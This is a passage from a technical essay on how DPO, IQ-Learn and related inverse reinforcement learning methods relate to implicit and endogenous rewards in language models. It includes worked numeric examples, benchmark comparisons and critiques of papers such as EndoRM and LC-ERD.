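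These gaps don't show that DPO borrowed from IQ-Learn. According to the DPO paper's statement of contributions, Archit Sharma started a discussion about weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and Rafailov proposed using autoregressive reward models and derived the DPO objective. The papers by Peters and Schaal and by Peng and colleagues are about weighted regression, so the citations fit this account. Ermon was one of three supervisors who "suggested ideas and experiments", but the statement doesn't specify which ideas. Still, readers of the 2023 paper would not have learned from it that a closely related method existed. *From r to Q\** added the missing credits a year later.

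Some later writers have given DPO more credit than its paper claimed. In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues call the closed-form link between reward and optimal policy the "key idea of DPO", but the DPO paper attributes the formula to earlier work.

### Available methods and standard ones

Several imitation learning methods trained without a reward model before DPO. Garg and colleagues compare twelve earlier entries in a table, counting online and offline versions separately. Six learn a reward: maximum-margin and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (two entries each), a maximum-likelihood method, and the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL, which share an entry. GAIL counts as learning a reward because its discriminator supplies the rewards during training. The six that don't are ASAF, SQIL, ValueDICE, behavioral cloning, regularised cloning, and EDM, which models how often the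 expert visits each state.

That list shows what a well-informed researcher knew about in 2021, not what people used. Garg and colleagues give a few hints about use. They describe behavioral cloning as widely used because it is simple and converges reliably, call GAIL and ValueDICE "popular", and mention a variety of work that built on GAIL's adversarial approach. Their main online comparisons were with GAIL, SQIL and ValueDICE, and the last two have no reward network. But authors choose baselines partly to show off a new method, and these remarks predate DPO by two years.

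On this evidence, cloning, which has no reward model, was standard, and adversarial training, which usually has one, was at least common. Computing a reward from a Q-function or policy had certainly become a respectable research topic, but the evidence is too thin to say it had become standard practice.

Learning from human preferences relied more clearly on a reward model. Liu and colleagues call RLHF the predominant way of aligning language models, and RLHF usually trains one. Language-model developers already imitated demonstrations without a reward model, since supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning. They added one when they moved from demonstrations to comparisons. DPO changed how models are trained on comparisons, so whether imitation learning already did without a reward model doesn't settle whether DPO was new.

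### What DPO added

Training without an environment is weak evidence that DPO is novel, because behavioral cloning, ValueDICE and offline IQ-Learn also do it. The lack of a Q-function is not much stronger evidence, because ASAF also trained only a policy, though it had to generate new trajectories in every round.

The exact cancellation in DPO's loss is a better argument. Random transitions bias IQ-Learn's loss, and its penalty term determines which reward it recovers. DPO's loss has neither problem, though much of its exactness comes from the setting, in which no later states need a value.

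The logistic loss also matters in practice. A cruder method would raise the log-probability of every preferred response and lower that of every rejected one, always with the same force. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without DPO's weighting can make a language model degenerate. DPO weights each pair by

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. If the model already ranks the preferred response higher by 2, the weight is 0.12. If it ranks the rejected response higher by 2, the weight is 0.88, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. Any logistic loss behaves like this, including the ones for ordinary reward models and for ASAF's discriminator. DPO's contribution was to apply it to the policy with human comparisons.

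DPO's strongest claim to novelty is scale. Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on simulated robots and video games, and nobody could have inferred from those results that a loss on policy log-ratios would rival PPO on text. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it could. People who compared the summaries directly preferred DPO's to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% when it asked only which was better. DPO's lead over PPO is small and depends on the judge, but its procedure is much simpler.

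## Implicit rewards in language models

When a language model writes text, each token it chooses is added to the text so far, so the next state is always known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore describes writing as a decision process with known transitions and a missing reward. The inverse soft Bellman operator can recover that reward if the model's logits are treated as soft Q-values.

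### The reward for a token

Let $f(s,a)$ be the logit of token $a$ after text $s$. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, a token's reward is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next position:

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \log\sum_{a'}\exp f(s',a').$$

Running the model once over a finished response gives the logits at every position, and therefore the reward for every token. Scoring a token that isn't in the response requires another run, because the formula uses the logits that would follow it.

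The logit $f(s,a)$ equals $\log\pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. Adding up the rewards for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ therefore gives

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \log\pi(y \mid x) + V(x) - V(s_{\mathrm{end}}).$$

The total reward is the response's log-likelihood, plus a term for the prompt, minus a term for the point where the response ends. The last term is 0 if the response ends with a stop token, but it affects the total if a length limit cuts the response off.

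Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and can choose between only two tokens at each step. The logits are 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "Lyon", so the prompt's soft value is $V(x) = 3.127$. After "Paris", the stop token has a logit of 5 and a comma has a logit of 4, so the soft value there is 5.313. The reward is $3 - 5.313 = -2.313$ for "Paris" and 5 for stopping. These rewards add up to 2.687, which equals the response's log-likelihood, −0.440, plus the prompt's soft value, 3.127.

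Training on next-token prediction fits only the probabilities, which stay the same if every logit in a context rises or falls by the same amount. The table gives three sets of logits for the position after "Paris". In each of them, the stop token has a probability of 73%:

| Logits for stop and comma | Reward for "Paris" | Reward for stop | Total | Total with $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
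| 5 and 4 | −2.313 | 5 | 2.687 | 2.437 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.687 | 1 | 2.687 | 2.637 |
| 2.687 and 1.687 | 0 | 2.687 | 2.687 | 2.553 |

(The last column multiplies the second token's reward by 0.95 and leaves the soft values undiscounted.)

This ambiguity is especially large in text because each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token. We can therefore choose the offsets one position at a time and give every token except the last any reward we like. The last token receives the rest of the total.

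A language model can easily represent these offsets. Its last layer typically computes each logit as the dot product of a token vector and a context vector $h(s)$. Adding the same vector $u$ to every token vector adds $u \cdot h(s)$ to every logit in that context. This changes the token rewards but not the probabilities, if the model doesn't also use the token vectors to represent its input. Weight decay or a penalty on large soft values would favour some offsets over others, but for reasons unrelated to what the writers of the training text wanted.

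### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

*SequenceMatch*, by Chris Cundy and Stefano Ermon, applies inverse soft-Q learning to text to reduce compounding errors. It trains on the model's own samples as well as recorded text, and minimises the same mixed chi-squared divergence as LS-IQ.

A language model that can only add tokens can't undo a mistake, so SequenceMatch gives it a backspace action that deletes the previous token. The demonstrations never use this action, but the model can still learn its value because deleting a bad token leads back to familiar text, which should have a higher soft value. Cundy and Ermon report that their method improved on next-token training in text generation and arithmetic.

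Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) mostly used offline IQ-Learn in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because generating samples is slow. The offline loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus the squared penalty on the implicit reward, so some offsets give a lower loss than others. But the penalty favours small rewards, which aren't necessarily on the tokens that matter.

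Fine-tuning data often contain only one response to each prompt. In that case, as with any deterministic expert, an improvement over ordinary fine-tuning must come from how the penalty affects the network's generalisation. The results fit this account. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, a news summarisation dataset, ordinary fine-tuning overfitted and its scores fell during training, while IQ-Learn's scores did not. IQ-Learn's gains were also larger for small datasets and long responses.

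Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on XSUM and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, summaries of Reddit posts and English-to-German translation. IQ-Learn matched or slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning on each task's measures and produced more varied responses. On PaLM 2, the improvement appeared mainly at low sampling temperatures. GAIL worked with T5 only when training started from a fine-tuned model, and it was very hard to stabilise with PaLM 2.

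For the largest T5 model, one IQ-Learn update took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for ordinary fine-tuning. Generating new samples would have added 1.82 seconds. On GSM8K with the smallest T5 model, adding such samples made responses more varied but hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that training on new samples helps less in text because the model cannot undo a wrong token. SequenceMatch removes this limitation by adding a backspace.

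They also checked whether the implicit rewards measured quality. For each task, they computed the rank correlation between a sampled response's total reward and its score on the task's own measure:

| Task | Measure | IQ-Learn with some new samples | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
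| GSM8K | Correct answer, with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Some of the difference may come from the new samples rather than the penalty, since only the IQ-Learn models trained on them. Wulfmeier and colleagues say the samples were important for consistent correlations. They attribute the low figure on GSM8K to the measure, which considers only the final answer. GSM8K is also the task where a reward for correctness would be most useful.

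The test pooled responses to different prompts, so its near-zero correlations do not prove that ordinary fine-tuning produces useless rewards. Each prompt adds its own soft value to the total, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves that value arbitrary, which could hide a real relationship between likelihood and quality. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

### Rewards from an existing model's logits

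In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) take the reward from a trained language model without further training. They call it the endogenous reward and argue that every model trained on next-token prediction contains one. Their proof starts from offline IQ-Learn without a penalty, which has the same objective as next-token prediction, so a trained model's logits are a solution, as are those logits with any offsets added. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another 2025 result, which equates token-level fine-tuning with inverse Q-learning, and the accompanying claim that this fine-tuning learns a reward for each token. The offsets leave those rewards undetermined too.

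Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the true reward from the expert's policy alone, so their guarantee covers only comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. They assume that the expert follows the soft-optimal policy for the true reward. If the model's log-probability for each token is off by at most $\epsilon$, then over $H$ tokens its predicted preference probability is off by at most $H\epsilon/2$ at a temperature of 1. This bound holds because the prompt terms cancel, each response contributes an error of at most $H\epsilon$, and the logistic function's slope is at most one quarter.

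For 500-token responses and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A bound of 0.1 would require $\epsilon = 0.0004$ for every token. The assumption about the expert is also doubtful for pretraining data, which come from many writers with different aims. Li and colleagues themselves explain that a response gets a higher reward if it is common in the training data.

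They tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that asks reward models to pick the better of two responses. Their reward, EndoRM, came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generative verifier in the table uses the same model but asks it whether a response is good and takes the probability of a yes. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
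|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model, 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Tulu 2 trained with DPO, 13B | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

EndoRM's average is impressive for a method that needs no training, but its lead over Skywork depends on chat, since Skywork did better on maths, code and safety. On the hard pairs, EndoRM did no better than guessing, while the verifier got 57.8% right with the same underlying model. Giving the four subjects equal weight would raise EndoRM's average to 71.5 and leave Skywork's at 70.1, so the size of the lead also depends on how the scores are averaged.

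Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an instruction-tuned model. If its developers had already trained it on preferences, its probabilities would reflect those preferences. The experiment therefore can't show that next-token prediction alone produced the reward.

The score in these tests also differs from the one in the theory because Li and colleagues weight the tokens. On RM-Bench, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches a floor of 0.03. They reason that early tokens influence later ones, but they do not explain the numbers they chose, which differ between benchmarks. With unequal weights, the soft values along the response no longer cancel. As the last column of the first table shows, three models with identical probabilities can then give the same response different scores. The benchmark result therefore depends partly on offsets that the theory does not determine.

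EndoRM also responds to instructions. Li and colleagues gave it system prompts for four fields and tested each prompt on responses written for all four. With the academic prompt, it chose correctly on 76.9% of academic pairs but only 52.6% of entertainment pairs. With the entertainment prompt, its accuracy was 72.1% on entertainment pairs and 30.4% on academic pairs. A trained reward model would usually need new data to change its standards this much. But the results are also consistent with the prompt simply changing which response the model would be more likely to write.

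### Reinforcement learning on a model's own likelihood

Li and colleagues use the endogenous reward to improve the model it came from. Training with an entropy bonus at the model's own temperature would leave the model unchanged, because it is already optimal for its implicit reward. They therefore leave the bonus out, so the best policy always produces the response with the highest total reward, which for a given prompt is the most likely response under the original model.

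They prove that this policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to $H$, while their bound for the original model grows with $H^2$. Both are upper bounds, so they don't guarantee an improvement in any particular case. Foster, Block and Misra's analysis also gives cloning a linear rate in $H$ in some cases. The proof relies on the assumption that an expert's less likely responses are worse ones. Cundy and Ermon point out that language models often repeat themselves or write gibberish at low sampling temperatures, so the most likely text is not always good.

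Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, using a frozen copy of the same model to compute the reward and a KL coefficient of 0.01. If the reward were the plain log-likelihood and the KL penalty applied to departures from the original model, the best policy would raise each response's original probability to the power of 101 and rescale the results to sum to 1. A response with an original probability of 2% would then be about 178 times as likely as one that started at 1.9%. Training stops well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model towards its own most typical responses.

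Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks, from an average of 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0% to 20.4%. These gains are useful, but they probably didn't come from rewarding correct answers. Each token's weight was 5% lower than the previous token's, so the first 50 tokens carried about 92% of the weight in a long response, and a maths solution usually states its answer later than that. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the original model drifts into Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution. Much of the improvement could come from learning to start responses in a more typical way. The experiment didn't compare these results with those from using a trained reward model, or from sampling the original model at a lower temperature.

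Li and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure works only once, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. They also warn that training a model on its own implicit reward may strengthen its biases and factual errors.

### A claim that the reward is unique

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the endogenous reward and claim that it is unique. They accept that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a shaping term. But they argue that because a language model has to normalise its probabilities over the vocabulary at every step, this term is fixed, which "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity". They say this leaves the unique reward with the smallest norm that fits the data.

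The capital-of-France example contradicts this. The softmax turns all three sets of logits into probabilities that sum to one, and all three fit the data equally well, yet their token rewards differ. Normalisation computes a soft value from whatever logits the model has, but it does not favour one set of offsets over another. Ordinary training does not select the smallest reward either. The squared rewards add up to 30.3 in the first row and 3.8 in the second, but both rows have the same likelihood. Selecting the smallest reward requires a penalty like the one in IQ-Learn.

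The mistake has little effect on the reward that LC-ERD trains on. The method adds a shaping term of its own, based on a potential

$$\Phi(s) = V(s) - \beta K(s),$$

where $K(s)$ is the KL divergence from the current policy to a "consensus" policy. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the endogenous reward cancels both soft values and leaves

$$R(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(a \mid s) + \beta\big(K(s) - \gamma K(s')\big).$$

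The offsets have disappeared, so it doesn't matter here whether they were unique. They can still matter in another part of the loss, which penalises the squared difference between the current model's logits and the consensus logits. Two models that write identical text can therefore incur a large penalty if their offsets differ.

To build the consensus, Chen and colleagues sample 64 responses to each question, keep those whose final answer passes a check, and combine the model's logits along the remaining responses. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B solved 46.2% of problems before training, 53.9% after training with EndoRM and 65.2% with LC-ERD. The check may explain much of the gap between the two methods. According to the paper's appendix, it can use a verifier or the known answer, and either one adds information about correctness that the logits don't contain. Chen and colleagues also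 report that a score for logical consistency rose from 48.1 to 91.2. That score measures agreement with the same consensus that the method trains the model towards, so it is not independent evidence of better reasoning.

### What a separate reward model can add

Log-likelihood measures how probable a particular wording is, not how good the answer is. Suppose a model has ten equally likely ways of phrasing the correct answer to a question, each with a probability of 6%, and one stock phrase for a wrong answer, with a probability of 20%. The model answers correctly 60% of the time. The log-likelihood is −2.81 for each correct response and −1.61 for the wrong one, so the endogenous reward is higher for the wrong answer. A separate reward model can give all ten correct phrasings the same high score, because its scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to sum to 1.

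Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of the endogenous reward, which they say measures statistical likelihood rather than sound deduction. Longer responses, like unusual ones, tend to have a lower log-likelihood. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token response has a log-likelihood of −22 and a 200-token response has one of −45. EndoRM reduces this effect by giving later tokens less weight, but the answer is often at the end of the response.

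The wording problem affects DPO's implicit reward less, because dividing by the reference policy's probability removes part of the effect of common phrasing. If the reference policy gave each correct phrasing 3% and the wrong answer 30%, then with $\beta = 1$ the implicit rewards would be 0.69 for each correct response and −0.41 for the wrong one. This ranking depends on whether training moved the probabilities of these responses in the right direction. If no comparison in the training data resembles them, the log-ratio reflects side effects of training.

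On RM-Bench, the DPO-trained Tulu 2 had the lowest average of the four trained models that Li and colleagues list, and it got 37.7% of the hard pairs right, well below chance. Li and colleagues describe all four as explicitly trained reward models, although a DPO-trained policy has an implicit reward. The models also differ in size and training data, so the results don't show that the type of reward caused the gap. A fair test would train models with implicit and explicit rewards from the same base model on the same comparisons, then score them on unfamiliar prompts.

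Prompting a model to judge an answer is another way to avoid training a reward model. Li and colleagues present generative verifiers as a special case of the endogenous reward, with "Yes" as a one-token response. But the prompt includes the answer under review, so the soft value of the prompt differs between answers and no longer cancels. Generative verifiers omit that term and use only the probability of "Yes". Their scores make sense as the model's judgement, but the argument from inverse reinforcement learning doesn't justify them.

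The main alternative for rewarding individual steps is a process reward model, which developers train separately to score each step of a solution. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-72B, the method with a process reward model solved 58.4% of the MATH problems and EndoRM solved 53.9%. On the hardest level, they solved 51.9% and 44.1%. LC-ERD did better than both without using a separate reward model, solving 58.1% on the hardest level, but it drew 64 samples per question and checked their answers.

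The soft Q-function can also have its own network, separate from the language model that writes the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes Q-RM, which trains a dedicated model on preference data to output a Q-value for each token. The language model no longer has to supply the reward, but developers again have to train and run a second model.
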